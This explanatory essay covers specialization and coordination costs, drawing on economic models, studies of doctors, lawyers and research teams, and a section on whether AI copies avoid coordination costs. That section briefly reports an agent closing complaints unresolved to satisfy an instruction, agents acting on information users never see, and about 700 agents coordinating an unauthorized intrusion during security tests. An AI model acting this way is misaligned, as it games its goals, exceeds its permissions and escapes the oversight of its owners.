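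In an example from the 1989 article, an expedition to Mongolia found that local people used fossils for geomancy (a way of judging the influences of a place) and dissolved them in liquid to drink. They guarded the fossil beds against paleontologists, who valued the fossils just as highly for other reasons. The two groups understood the fossils differently, so there was plenty of interpretive flexibility. But they had no common work to organize, so the fossils would probably not count as a boundary object by Star's fuller definition.

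Researchers also describe successes more often than failures. Suppose someone visits ten successful projects and finds that nine had a shared prototype. If nine out of ten failed projects had one too, the prototype does not explain the success. Carlile did include a company that fell behind.

The museum was also a success. Star and Griesemer acknowledge a managerial bias in their account, because the university's archives kept the papers of the director and the patron, while the amateurs' records are scattered. A collector who found the notebooks too much trouble and gave up would have left little record.

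Star and Griesemer also acknowledge that groups can settle their differences by coercion or by silencing one side. From the outside, a form people had to fill out can look much like one they agreed on. Star and Griesemer write that protocols which simply impose one group's view are sure to fail, but they describe no protocol that failed for this reason. Grinnell's rules were strict, and he had the patron's financial backing.

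A stronger test would give some teams a shared form, prototype or tool and withhold it from similar teams, then compare how long they spend explaining things and how good their results are. In an experiment at Procter & Gamble, some specialists worked with an AI assistant and others without one, which comes closer to this test than the field studies do.

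## The dispute over whether broad AI systems would escape these costs

Many coordination costs arise because people learn slowly, have different interests and can tell one another only part of what they know. AI may not share these limits. The economists Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh, in *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), argue that the obstacles that stop human firms from growing indefinitely seem "intrinsic to humans but not to AI". If so, one system with broad knowledge, or many copies of it, could combine specialties with low coordination costs. Skeptics reply that much of the cost comes from dividing knowledge at all, so AI systems that divide it among themselves would also face that cost.

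The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel makes the boldest case that AI would escape these costs in *What fully automated firms will look like*, a 2025 essay developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. He imagines a company in which AI does every job. The company could copy its best engineer, or a whole team that works well together, and merge what the copies learn into one central system. Patel assumes AI that can do almost anything a person can, and he was only 25 percent sure his picture was roughly right.

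### Learning a field once

In the garage example, two mechanics gained by specializing because neither had to study what the other already knew. Copies of an AI system could get that gain without specializing. If one system studied brakes and transmissions for 400 hours and the garage ran a hundred copies of it, the total study time would be 400 hours. A hundred human mechanics would need 20,000 hours if they specialized and 40,000 if each learned everything. The copies also wouldn't have to pass cars from one to another.

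Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks on which language models are based, explains in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023) that copies of a model can also share learning as it happens. Training makes many small changes to a model's weights, and thousands of identical copies can each study different data and then average their changes. If one copy would raise a weight by 0.04 and another would lower it by 0.02, both raise it by 0.01. The copies are then identical again, and each has learned from data that only the other saw. Knowledge that depends on particular hardware, as a brain's does, can pass only to a learner who imitates the holder, which Hinton calls "a slow and painful process".

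People might then need one another's expertise less. In Cunningham's *A Knowledge-Sharing Model of LLMs* (2025), people consult a chatbot when they cannot answer a question but expect the answer to be public. The model predicts that they will do more for themselves and trade less, which would reverse some of the specialization Smith described.

But Patel himself expects the copies to specialize. He thinks facts take so little room to store that every copy can have most of them. Even Llama-7B, a small model with 7 billion weights, knew more about both particle physics and leaky drains than any non-expert. Complex skills and tacit knowledge seem to take up far more room, so he expects different copies to have different ones. Specialization makes merging harder, because Hinton's averaging relies on the copies being identical. Patel suggests that specialized copies could pass on what they learn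 through summaries, internal states or direct edits to the central system's weights.

Models also have to learn whatever is not in their weights. Developers usually freeze the weights before people use a model, so every copy that needs newer findings has to read them into its own context. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) note in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that a context could hold between a few hundred and about two thousand pages. A copy that fills it with one field's papers has less room for another's. Instructions can also crowd one another. In *Economy of Minds* (2026), where agents bid for work, specialists often outbid a generalist that had every tool, because the generalist's instructions had to cover too many things.

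### Whether copies want the same thing

Mechanics who split their revenue have a reason to slack off that copies of an AI lack, because the copies take no share of the revenue. Hadfield and Koh add that developers could in principle design an AI's goals so that it never shirks. Patel concludes that an automated firm would have no employees pursuing their own aims.

This conclusion depends on how well developers can specify goals. Hadfield and Koh compare the problem to an incomplete contract. A developer cannot list every case when deciding what to reward in training, so nobody can be sure what the resulting system is trying to achieve. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes a related point about users' instructions. An AI agent does not seek leisure or a bigger department, but if told to resolve customers' complaints quickly, it may close them unresolved. It may also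 act on information that the user never sees and would have rejected.

Two copies of the same AI model can have opposing goals if their instructions differ. *How to Count AIs* (2026) imagines two copies of Anthropic's model Claude, one told to book a flight to Istanbul and the other told that the flight should go to Copenhagen. It is hard to predict whether they would cooperate or compete. A laboratory can create such a conflict on purpose by telling one copy to defend a hypothesis and another to attack it.

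Copies may also cooperate well on something their owner does not want. According to *Organizing Intelligence*, about 700 agents coordinated an unauthorized intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face during security tests in July 2026. Patel expects the conflict of interest to move to the top of the firm, where AI managers would know everything about the business and shareholders would know no more than they do now. Copies would probably bargain and shirk less among themselves, but their owners would still have to pay for supervision.

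### What a message leaves out

*Organizing Intelligence* notes that copies can hand over a complete working state, including half-finished calculations and everything in their contexts, while a human colleague has to summarize. Patel imagines copies exchanging internal states, the numbers a network computes as it processes text, without turning them into words. He expects this to end almost all miscommunication. But in a footnote he considers that they may do better to keep communicating in separate tokens, though not necessarily in a human language, because compressing a thought can help turn it into an insight.

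Even knowledge that is handed over perfectly takes up space in the recipient's context. Suppose ten copies each have 200,000 tokens in context, and an eleventh, whose context can hold 1 million, needs what they know. Together the ten hold 2 million tokens, twice what would fit. They therefore have to summarize, and each has to decide what to leave out without knowing what the others found. A copy that has read the fish-oil articles might report the effects on cholesterol and omit blood viscosity. A copy that has read only about Raynaud's syndrome could not then find Swanson's link between the two from that summary.

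Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, express this loss mathematically. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything in the full context and *M* a message written from *C*. Then

I(*Y*; *C*) ≥ I(*Y*; *M*)

where I(*Y*; *X*) measures how much knowing *X* reduces uncertainty about *Y*. An agent that has *C* could write *M* for itself and then do whatever the recipient would have done, so at its best it can do no worse than the recipient.

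*PACE* (2026) points out that the guarantee holds only if both sides have the same total budget for reasoning and the single agent reasons as well over a long context as over a short one. Models often lose track of details in long texts, so a good summary may help more than the full record. All the material must also fit in the context. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) proves a similar result for a decision-maker who sees every agent's output, and adds that a hierarchy of agents becomes a reasonable design once those outputs no longer fit in the context.

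Within those limits, the mathematics supports one broad system over a team of copies. It is therefore a stronger objection to Patel's firm, which relies on copies, than to the idea that breadth reduces coordination costs.

### One mind for many fields

The economist Robin Hanson draws on his own career to argue for breadth in a 2026 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias. Someone who knows *N* fields can try applying the tools of one to the problems of another, with *N*(*N*−1)/2 pairs to choose from. Ten fields give 45 pairs and a thousand give 499,500. Each new field is worth more than the one before, because it can be paired with every field already known.

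Brooks used the same expression to count the pairs of people in a team who must spend time communicating. If one system can hold all the fields, it avoids this coordination cost, which is the one that grows fastest in a team, and it gains more opportunities to connect fields as the number of pairs grows.

Hanson also thinks that fields fail to understand one another. Experts use one version of their ideas among themselves and present another to outsiders, and people in other fields reject the expert version if it differs from the one they know. He argues that this leaves fields with contradictory beliefs about important topics. He suggests having language models compare pairs of distant fields, replace conflicting beliefs with consistent ones, and repeat. He acknowledges that the models may not yet reason well enough to do this.

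Copies of an AI system that share a vocabulary could still have misunderstandings of the kind Carlile described. If one copy has the jet-engine designers' plans in its context and another has the mechanics' repair records, they could take "easy to service" to mean different things. But a copy has no career built on fuel efficiency to protect, so it might give up a favored design more readily than an engineer would. People would remain harder to persuade. Hanson observes that members of a discipline tend to resist corrections from outside, and they may still do so when a machine finds the contradiction.

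### The price of looking

Patel asked a scientist on his podcast why, if breadth is so valuable, models that had memorized so much had made so few connections. He thought that even a moderately intelligent person with that much in memory would notice two causes of the same symptom and see a possible cure, which is roughly what Swanson did. In *Dwarkesh's Question*, a 2025 post on the blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Alex Tabarrok reported that Patel had received no good answers. Tabarrok had joked in 2023 that models probably had made such connections, but that "we just haven't asked them". He was now less sure.

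AI has since made major discoveries. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to Patel's interview *Noam Brown* (2026), the agents used 130 billion tokens over 88 hours. But Navier–Stokes was a known problem, and Patel's question was mainly about connections that nobody had thought to look for.

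The essayist Gwern Branwen replied to Patel in *LLM Daydreaming* (2025) that models think only when someone gives them a task, while a person's mind keeps wandering between tasks. He proposed a "day-dreaming loop" that would make up for this:

1. A program picks two random items from a store of facts.
2. A model looks for a connection that is not obvious, such as a hypothesis or an analogy.
3. A second model, or the same one with different instructions, scores the result for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
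4. The program adds good results to the store, where later rounds can combine them with other items.

Almost all the pairs would be useless, so the search would take a lot of computation. Branwen roughly guessed, based on how people think, that it might take up to twenty times as much as the model's ordinary work. He doubts that the program could reduce this much by checking only closely related items, because the most distant pairs may be the important ones.

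The number of tokens needed depends largely on what the program pairs. Checking Hanson's 499,500 pairs of fields at 1,000 tokens each would take about 500 million tokens, a tiny fraction of the Navier–Stokes effort. But Swanson linked particular findings, not fields. Checking all of the roughly 5 billion pairs among 100,000 findings at the same rate would take 5 trillion tokens, nearly forty times what OpenAI's agents used. And 1,000 tokens may be too few to judge whether a connection is real.

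A single broad AI system does not need to get two specialists to talk, but it still has to find out which two subjects are worth combining. A better sense of which pairs are promising would shorten that search, as it does for a good human researcher.

### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

In 1945 Hayek gave two reasons for leaving decisions to people on the spot. The first was that much useful knowledge concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as a truck about to make a half-empty journey, and the people who have it cannot pass it on in time. The second was that even if they could, no single mind could take it all in.

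Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think that AI weakens both parts. Software can now learn some know-how by observing experts at work, for example from recordings of their conversations or eye movements, and sales records can give a distant headquarters much of what a shopkeeper once knew. AI can also take in far more information at once than a person. Their model of a company with many shops combines the two effects. Once the managers' knowledge can travel, central ownership is certain to be better if

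*G* > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + *f* × (*N*+1)/(*N*−1))

Here *N* is the number of shops and *K* is the number headquarters can keep track of. *G* is how many times more valuable a manager's effort becomes when headquarters coordinates the shops, and *f* is the share of that effort's uncoordinated value that the manager could get without headquarters.

Suppose there are ten shops and *f* is 0.2. If headquarters can keep track of four shops, central control is better only if coordination makes effort more than 3.1 times as valuable. If AI lets headquarters keep track of all ten, a gain of about 25 percent is enough. But if the managers' knowledge cannot be passed to headquarters, in the model it is better to leave the managers in charge of the shops, as Hayek would have.

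Brynjolfsson and Hitzig illustrate the trend with Mrs. Fields Cookies, whose central computer system told stores in the 1980s when to mix dough and when to hand out samples. Retailing is a favorable case because every sale leaves a record. A laboratory technician may know that a certain cell culture dies if its flask is left near a window, and no instrument may have recorded why. Copying an AI system copies whatever know-how it has, as Patel stresses, but the system has to acquire that know-how first.

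Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge other limits. Models have trouble with cases that seldom appear in their data. Distance can also matter. A signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, and the reply takes as long again, so a rover has to make some decisions itself. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect such cases to become less common as AI improves. This may take longer in research, because much of the work involves situations nobody has met before.

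### If specializing brings no gain

Becker and Murphy's formula makes it easier to see what would have to be true for copies to work best alone. The reading that follows is an inference, since they were writing about people. In the formula, the gain from specializing, θ, is the only reason to form a team. If every copy already has every skill in its weights, narrowing its work does not make it better at anything, so θ is 0. Net output per head is then

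y = A·H^γ − λ·n^β

which falls with every added member. The best team is one, however cheap coordination becomes.

A small gain from specializing would change this result if coordination cost were also low. The table uses the earlier worked example, in which a lone worker produces 100 before coordination cost and β is 1.

| Gain from specializing (θ) | Coordination cost (λ) | Best team size | Net output per head |
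|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 25 | 250 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 90 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 167 | 150 |
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 90 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 100 |

Patel's firm, with its many specialized copies, corresponds to the third row, which requires θ to be above 0. Patel gives one reason for this when he says that complex skills take up much of a model's weights, and limited contexts are another. People who expect one system to do everything are in effect assuming that one of the last two rows applies.

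Copies also cannot make up for one another's weaknesses. In *Organizing Intelligence*, a worker who scores 9 for coding and 1 for writing has a combined competence of 1.8, because the weaker skill limits the stronger one. Pairing that worker with someone who has the opposite scores gives the team a competence of 5, while two copies of the coder would still have 1.8. Hadfield and Koh add that copies may make the same mistakes, which would make them poor at checking one another's work.

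*Organizing Intelligence* still gives teams of copies an advantage, because its formula assumes that dividing work raises output for AI as it does for people. The best team size is 1.75/(1 − *c*) − 1, where *c* measures how well the members coordinate. It is 6 when *c* is 0.75 and 34 when *c* is 0.95. Without the gain from dividing work, the smallest possible team is again best if *c* is below 1. If *c* is above 1, each member gains more from building on colleagues' results than it loses in divided attention, so output per head keeps rising with team size even without specialization. Becker and Murphy's formula has no term for the gain from building on colleagues' results, so the θ = 0 reading could fail in this case.

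Output per head also leaves out how long the work takes. If one agent needs 1,000 hours to solve a problem, and ten copies working together lose 10 percent of their effort to coordination, the ten use about 1,110 hours of computing but finish in 111 hours. Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI, gave Patel a similar explanation of their purpose. He said they are less efficient because no single agent has all the context, but nobody wants to wait three years for an answer. If all 10,000 of the Navier–Stokes agents ran for the full 88 hours, they used about a hundred years of agent time. A single agent with the whole problem in its context might have needed less, but it probably would not have finished yet.

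## Evidence from doctors, lawyers and cities

To test whether market size or coordination cost limits specialization, economists have mostly compared how narrow people's work is in small and large places. The two explanations are hard to separate this way because large cities usually have both more customers and easier coordination. A family doctor in a city may refer patients with rashes to a dermatologist because the city has enough of these patients to keep one busy, or because the dermatologist works down the street and uses the same records system.

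To separate the limits that market size and coordination costs place on specialization, a researcher needs to compare places that differ in one but not the other. Few studies come close to this.

### Narrower work in bigger places

Baumgardner (1988), in *Physicians' Services and the Division of Labor across Local Markets*, found that American general practitioners performed a narrower range of procedures in more populous counties. Those who worked fewer hours also performed a narrower range, perhaps because a doctor with less time can keep in practice at fewer procedures.

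General practitioners in counties with more elderly people also had a narrower range, which is more useful for telling the two explanations apart. Elderly people enlarge the market because they need more medical care, but there is no obvious reason why they would make it easier for doctors to work together. Patients with several illnesses probably make it harder.

Even so, a larger market does not necessarily make everyone more specialized. In *The Division of Labor, Local Markets, and Worker Organization*, a theoretical companion paper, Baumgardner shows that specialization rises with the number of local producers if they cooperate but may fall if they don't. For example, a doctor who loses some of her skin patients to a new competitor may look for other kinds of work to fill her day.

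One profession may not represent the whole economy. In *Is the Division of Labour Limited by the Extent of the Market?*, Duranton and Jayet (2011) used records of more than five million workers from the 1990 French census. No census lists the tasks people do, so they looked at rare occupations. They ranked the occupations within each of 111 industries by how few people held them, and compared 360 urban areas. The share of workers in the rarest quarter of occupations was on average 70 percent larger in Paris than in the smallest cities. If that share were 10 percent in a small city, it would be 17 percent in Paris.

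Duranton and Jayet give essentially Smith's explanation, that drivers repair the trucks themselves in towns with too little repair work to occupy a mechanic. But lower coordination costs in Paris could produce the same pattern.

Their measure is also imperfect because some occupational titles cover several specialties, and because a factory's cleaners are counted in another industry once it hires an outside cleaning company. Duranton and Jayet got similar results with other definitions of rarity.

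In *Division of Labor and Productivity Advantage of Cities*, Tian (2021) counted the non-managerial occupations in Brazilian manufacturing plants from 2006 to 2014, using yearly records in which employers sort workers into more than 2,500 occupations. After adjusting for the plant's size, industry and mix of skills, a plant in a city 10 percent denser had about 0.25 percent more occupations. By this estimate, a plant in São Paulo has 19 percent more occupations than a similar plant in Itaperuna, a medium-sized city.

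The link also held among plants making uniform goods such as ice, sugar and plywood, so the count does not merely reflect city plants making more kinds of product. A harder problem is that firms choose where to locate. A firm whose product takes many specialists has more reason to accept a big city's high wages, so cities may attract specialized plants without making any plant more specialized.

Using a model of these choices, Tian estimates that division of labor within firms accounts for 17 percent of the productivity advantage of larger Brazilian cities. About half of this comes from firms choosing their location and half from the city's direct effect on a given firm. The model assumes that dividing work costs firms less or benefits them more in a larger city, so the estimate doesn't show whether the direct effect comes from customers or from coordination.

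### Which lawyers share a firm

Garicano and Hubbard (2009), in *Specialization, Firms, and Markets*, dealt with the separate problem that clients in a big city may want different things. They used confidential answers to the 1992 Census of Services, in which American law offices reported how many of their lawyers worked mainly in each of 13 fields. The data covered 26,151 offices and about half of the country's lawyers in private practice.

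Houston has 18 times the employment of Lubbock, Texas, and its companies probably need legal services that nobody in Lubbock asks for. Lubbock has about twice the employment of Abilene and may need twice as much of the same work. Garicano and Hubbard therefore based their conclusions on about 6,000 offices in small, fairly isolated counties, and adjusted for the mix of industries and the size of employers. After this adjustment, the share of lawyers' revenue from individuals did not vary with county size, which suggests that the adjustment worked.

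A doubling of a county's employment was associated with a 9.5 percentage point increase in the share of lawyers who specialized in one field and a 4.6 point increase in the share who worked in firms where everyone had the same field.

The second number is evidence that coordination costs between lawyers matter. Suppose that firms covered several fields only because clients like to get all their legal work done in one place. Twice as many clients would then allow each lawyer to specialize, but every firm would still cover the same range. Instead, about half of the additional specialization took place between firms. The proportion varied greatly by type of work:

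| Type of work | Rise in share of specialists when employment doubles | Part of the rise that occurs in single-field firms |
|---|---|---|
| Planning for businesses (such as corporate, tax and banking law) | 2.0 points | 14% |
| Disputes involving businesses (insurance, defense against negligence claims) | 1.9 points | 41% |
| Work for individuals (criminal, family, injury and probate law) | 3.3 points | 66% |

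The 14 percent is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the whole sample, only 5 percent of corporate lawyers worked in firms that practiced only their field, compared with half of criminal lawyers.

Garicano and Hubbard find an explanation based on referrals most convincing. Suppose a woman selling her company hires a corporate lawyer, and he notices a tax problem. A tax specialist would handle it better, but the corporate lawyer loses the fee if he sends her to another firm. He is tempted to keep the work and to pass on only clients who are not worth keeping. Other lawyers know this and become wary of referrals. Partners who agreed beforehand to share revenue have less reason to hold on to a client. Such an agreement is less useful in criminal law, because someone charged with burglary already knows what kind of lawyer to look for.

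The data give little support to another explanation, that partners share revenue to protect one another from slumps. Demand for banking, corporate and real estate lawyers rose together in the mid-1980s and fell together after 1987, so these lawyers could do little to protect one another. Yet they worked in the same firms more often than expected from their numbers.

Another possibility is that partners need to understand one another's work well enough to notice when someone is shirking. This would explain why lawyers most often had colleagues in their own field. But environmental law has little in common with corporate law, and corporate lawyers' share of the average environmental lawyer's firm was still 50 percent above their share of the profession. In the average insurance lawyer's firm, it was 50 percent below. Garicano and Hubbard did not observe referrals directly, so their explanation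 rests on which fields appear together in firms.

These results help to explain why some specialists join the same firm. They also seem to support the view that specialization is limited more by the size of the market than by coordination costs. Lawyers in a small county probably know one another and may trust one another more than lawyers in a larger one. So it is not obvious that coordination gets easier as small counties grow, but the number of clients clearly rises.

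### Patients who move

Other economists have tried to measure the coordination costs of dividing work. *Causes and Consequences of Fragmented Care Delivery* (Agha, Frandsen and Rebitzer, 2017) describes a healthy 70-year-old who developed sudden pain and fever, caused by a kidney stone and a liver tumor. Over 80 days the patient had five procedures and saw twelve clinicians. The primary care doctor contacted the others 40 times, and still had to correct a problem with the patient's electrolytes (salts in the blood) that arose from a cardiologist's decision.

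Researchers can measure how divided a patient's care is by squaring each doctor's share of the patient's visits, adding up the squares and subtracting the total from 1. A patient who visits one doctor ten times in a year scores 0, one who visits two doctors five times each scores 0.5, and one who visits ten doctors once each scores 0.9.

Comparing patients with high and low scores would be misleading, because sicker people see more doctors and also need more care. Agha and colleagues instead followed about 480,000 people on Medicare, the American public insurance program mainly for people over 65, who moved between regions from 2000 to 2010. After moving, each person had the same medical history but saw doctors with different habits.

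Patients' care soon came to resemble that of their new neighbors. On average, their scores changed by 63 percent of the difference between the two regions. Moving to a region where care was one standard deviation more divided, a difference of 0.069 in the score, raised the amount of care they used by 10.7 percent, or about $665 a year. That is a large effect for a small difference. Splitting ten visits between two doctors six to four instead of seven to three raises the score by almost as much, from 0.42 to 0.48.

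The movers saw 1.3 more doctors and other providers a year and made 2.2 more visits, but they made 0.5 fewer visits to primary care doctors. Spending on tests rose by 30 percent and on imaging and endoscopy by 21 percent. Visits to cardiologists rose by 13 percent, but visits to general surgeons hardly changed, probably because a primary care doctor can manage a patient's heart medicine but cannot perform surgery.

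Patients' use of care showed no trend before the move to suggest that those in worsening health were moving to regions with more doctors, which would have distorted the result. People who moved to regions with less divided care used less care afterward, and the drop was similar in size to the rise among people who moved the other way.

Higher spending could still reflect more expertise. Agha and colleagues therefore separated care divided among different kinds of specialist from care divided among several primary care doctors. Both raised the amount of care that patients used, but only division among primary care doctors raised hospital admissions. The effect of dividing primary care is probably the closest any of these studies comes to measuring a pure coordination cost, because a patient who sees four general practitioners instead of one gains little expertise. A one standard deviation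 increase in this kind of division was associated with 3.4 percent more care.

Some of the additional care was probably worthwhile. According to Dartmouth, where Agha taught, the published version of the study also found that patients in regions with more divided care received more vaccinations and more diabetes care that followed guidelines. Doctors in those regions may have had other habits, such as ordering tests more readily, that would have raised spending even if each patient had seen fewer doctors.

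Market size does not explain the regional differences. When Agha and colleagues adjusted for how urban each region was and how many primary care doctors and specialists it had, the estimate hardly changed. Their explanation is that doctors get better at whatever they do often. A doctor who refers many patients gets better at working with specialists, which makes further referrals more worthwhile, while a doctor who treats most problems herself gets better at treating them. Two regions with the same patients and supply of doctors can therefore settle into different ways of dividing the work. Neither Smith's account nor Becker and Murphy's includes this possibility.

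Coordination also seems to be easier within a single organization. In *The Impact of Organizational Boundaries on Healthcare Coordination and Utilization*, Agha, Ericson and Zhao studied patients whose primary care doctor had left the market. Those who switched to a doctor whose patients got their care from fewer organizations (by one standard deviation) used 21 percent less care. This held after adjusting for how many individual providers shared the care, so splitting care between organizations appears to increase its use separately from splitting it among providers. The result supports Grant's view that firms are good at combining specialists' work, but it could also reflect how larger organizations decide which tests to order.

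### Changing one limit at a time

Sales to distant customers enlarge a market without making it easier for neighbors to work together. In one of the most recent tests, Carollo, Cohen and Huang's count of American job titles, the number of titles is modestly linked to access to buyers elsewhere and much more strongly linked to population. The link with access to buyers is therefore closer to a pure effect of market size than the link with population, though not entirely pure, because the railroads that carried goods to distant buyers also carried mail and people.

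Exporters provide a similar test because they depend less on local customers. If big cities encouraged specialization only by supplying customers, city size should affect exporters' specialization less. In an earlier version of the Brazilian study, Tian (2019) found that the link between city size and the number of occupations was as strong in export-intensive industries as in others. This suggests that big cities offer something besides customers. However, exporters also sell at home, and the most specialized exporters may choose big cities.

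Tian used the Brazilian government's expansion of fast internet service as a change in coordination costs. Between 2012 and 2014 the government added 48,000 kilometers of main cable, in an order that depended largely on distance from the places where undersea cables come ashore. Tian followed about 92,000 plants for nine years and counted a plant as connected if a new cable passed within 250 kilometers.

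Before the cables arrived, the number of occupations followed the same trend in both groups of plants. Afterwards it rose by about 1.4 percent more in the connected group. A typical plant had about five occupations, so this is about one additional occupation for every fourteen or fifteen plants. One would expect roughly the same difference between two cities if one were 70 percent denser than the other. The effect on plants that used the new service may have been larger, because many plants within 250 kilometers of a cable probably did not use it.

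The rise was almost the same when Tian left out computer-related jobs, which a plant might add just to run its new connection. It was about 1 percent when Tian also excluded categories of work that were new to the plant. This makes it less likely that the rise came only from plants taking on new activities.

The result favors Becker and Murphy, who would expect easier communication to narrow people's work. In Dessein and Santos's model, easier communication can either narrow or broaden it. But fast internet also helps a plant find customers, and a plant that grows for that reason may add occupations. Tian acknowledges that the estimate includes such indirect effects.

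The new cables had a larger effect in larger cities. This fits Becker and Murphy's model if small places lack customers, because lower coordination costs then make jobs more specialized only where the market can support bigger teams.

The evidence from law firms partly fits this reading. Doubling employment went with a 9.5-point rise in the share of specialists in small counties, but only about 6 points in the full sample, which included the big cities. Specialization kept rising with size among the largest markets, as it would if the number of customers still mattered there or if coordination were easier in bigger cities. Sorting lawyers into 13 fields may also understate the rise, since a corporate lawyer who narrows her work to mergers still counts as a corporate lawyer.

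The evidence therefore supports both limits. Market size probably matters most in small places, and coordination cost probably matters more as places grow. The evidence does not support Becker and Murphy's stronger claim that knowledge and coordination were "by far" the more fundamental forces. The measured effect of better communication in Brazil is small, and nobody has measured both limits in the same workers.

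Medicine also gives reason to doubt that coordination costs always limit specialization. Becker and Murphy assume that the team that divides the work also bears these costs. But an American doctor who refers a patient to another specialist does not pay for the repeated scan or hospital stay that may follow. In Agha and colleagues' model, doctors who ignore part of these costs divide care more than is worthwhile.

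## Evidence from research teams

Researchers who study scientific teams have no equivalent of Medicare's spending records, so they look for coordination costs indirectly. They count teams' publications and citations, or ask project leaders what their projects achieved.

### Projects spread over several universities

Jonathon Cummings and Sara Kiesler studied collaborations funded by the US National Science Foundation (NSF). NESCent's reading list *Selected Papers on The Science of Science* describes their first study, from 2005, which covered 62 projects in one NSF program. Projects whose leaders came from many disciplines reported as many good outcomes as those with fewer disciplines, but projects whose leaders came from many universities reported fewer good outcomes and were significantly less well coordinated. Bringing distant colleagues together in person reduced the problem only slightly.

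Cummings and Kiesler (2007), in *Coordination costs and project outcomes in multi-university collaborations*, examined 491 NSF projects, whose outcomes included new knowledge, new tools and trained students. Projects did better when their leaders divided responsibility for tasks clearly and passed knowledge to one another. But the more universities a project involved, the less its leaders coordinated in these ways, and the fewer outcomes it produced.

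Cummings and Kiesler used a mediation analysis to test whether projects with more universities achieved less because they coordinated too little. This method measures how much outcomes fall as universities are added, first among all projects and then among projects that did the same amount of coordinating. If the drop is smaller in the second comparison, coordination accounts for at least part of it. They concluded that insufficient coordination did explain the poorer outcomes.

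This cost looks different from the one in Brooks's count, where people in a larger group spend more of their week talking. Here, the teams that most needed to coordinate did less of it and achieved less as a result. Counting the hours scientists spend in meetings would therefore understate their coordination costs.

But poor results can also lead to fewer meetings, because a team whose first experiments fail has less to discuss. Cummings (2018) reviewed research on scientific teams in *Science Policy Research Report* and classed both studies as weak evidence of cause and effect.

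The way agencies choose projects is a further problem. Cummings reports that in one grant review he and Kiesler examined, panels favored larger proposals with more universities over others that reviewers had rated equally good. He thinks this gives such teams a head start, but it could also make them look worse later. Suppose a panel funds proposals from one university if they score at least 80, and from three universities if they score at least 75. The three-university projects would probably be weaker on average, and would achieve less even if coordination took no effort.

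### Larger and more varied groups

Cummings, Kiesler and colleagues (2013), in *Group Heterogeneity Increases the Risks of Large Group Size*, followed 549 research groups. They compared each group's publications and citations before its project began with those five to nine years later, which helps account for the possibility that successful scientists join bigger groups. Larger groups produced more in total, but each additional member added less when the group included more disciplines or institutions.

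Harvard Business Review's *Smaller, More-Homogeneous Research Groups Are More Productive per Researcher* (2013) reports that, among groups with several disciplines, output per researcher was 42 percent lower in groups of thirteen than in groups of five. Suppose a group of five publishes 20 papers, or four each. A group of thirteen would then publish about 2.3 each, or 30 in total, while two separate groups of five would publish 40. In interviews, members of large, mixed groups complained that they did not know their colleagues well and had trouble communicating.

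Coordination costs are a plausible explanation for lower output per head in large, mixed groups, but part-time membership could also explain it. A statistician who helps with a clinical trial for a few hours a week counts as a whole member. If large, mixed groups have more such members, their output per head will be lower even if everyone works together perfectly. Cummings notes that researchers rarely know how much time each member spent on a project.

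The results also seem to conflict with the 2005 study, in which having more disciplines did no harm. But that study compared only 62 projects and relied on what their leaders reported. The later study tested whether having more disciplines changes what an extra member contributes. Both findings could be true if a few people can work across disciplines more easily than a dozen can.

Small studies mostly find that larger teams coordinate less well, while studies of millions of published papers mostly find that larger teams publish more and receive more citations. Cummings describes this contrast as a puzzle in his review. The large studies do not measure coordination. They also leave out teams that never published, so they would overstate the success of large teams if those teams fail more often than small ones.

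The number of authors on a paper can understate how many people worked on it. Cummings imagines a team of five that twice loses two members and replaces them, so that nine people have worked on a paper with five authors. Readers may also cite papers with many authors more often because they assume those papers are better.

In a study of 1.4 million papers, Sorin Krammer, who led the work, and his co-authors found that large teams often have more impact but struggle to get into the top journals. The University of Surrey announced the findings in *Size and diversity of research teams does not automatically equate to better research outcomes* (2023).

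Cummings considers an agency that has $1.5 million left and can fund either one team of fifteen or three teams of five. Based on the evidence he reviewed, he expects the large team to publish more if the work splits into fairly independent parts. He expects more from the three small teams if people from several disciplines or institutions must fit their work together closely. This is an informed judgment, because his review found no study that randomly assigned scientists to teams of different sizes.

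### Scientists who work across fields

A scientist can also cross disciplines without a large team. Leahey, Beckman and Stanko (2015), in *Prominent but Less Productive*, studied 854 scientists at 52 American research centers that work with industry, and about 32,000 of their articles. They gave each article a score based on the fields of the works it cites:

1 − Σ *s*ᵢⱼ × *p*ᵢ × *p*ⱼ

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of the references that belong to field *i*, and *s*ᵢⱼ measures how similar fields *i* and *j* are, based on how often papers cite them together. The sum runs over all pairs of fields, including each field paired with itself, and a field's similarity to itself is 1.

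An article that draws half of its references from one field and half from another scores 0.05 if the similarity of the two fields is 0.9, as it might be for two branches of engineering, and 0.45 if the similarity is 0.1. The average score in the sample was 0.62, and articles in *Nature* averaged 0.71.

Scientists with higher interdisciplinarity scores published less but were cited more. *The Perks and Perils of Interdisciplinary Research* (Leahey, 2018) reports that a 0.10 increase in the score was associated with 9.6 percent fewer papers over a career and 6.2 percent more citations. In the 2015 draft, whose estimates differ slightly, a scientist near the top of the range published 24 articles and received 297 citations, compared with 26 articles and 253 citations for one near the bottom.

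That gain does not account for the visibility a scientist loses by publishing less. When the draft includes this loss, the total effect on citations is slightly negative. Interdisciplinary work was also riskier, with more papers that attracted many citations and more that attracted few.

The scientists chose what to work on, so those who crossed fields may already have differed from those who did not. Leahey and colleagues therefore compared each scientist's output across years. Scientists published fewer papers in years when they did more interdisciplinary work, so the result does not simply reflect differences in talent. It could still reflect timing, for example if scientists turn to a distant field when their usual research has stalled.

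Several further results suggest that the drop in output comes from integrating knowledge, not from having a wide range of it. When Leahey and colleagues counted the fields a scientist cited, ignoring how far apart they were, scientists who cited more fields published more. So did those who wrote about different fields in separate papers. Output fell only when scientists combined distant fields in the same paper.

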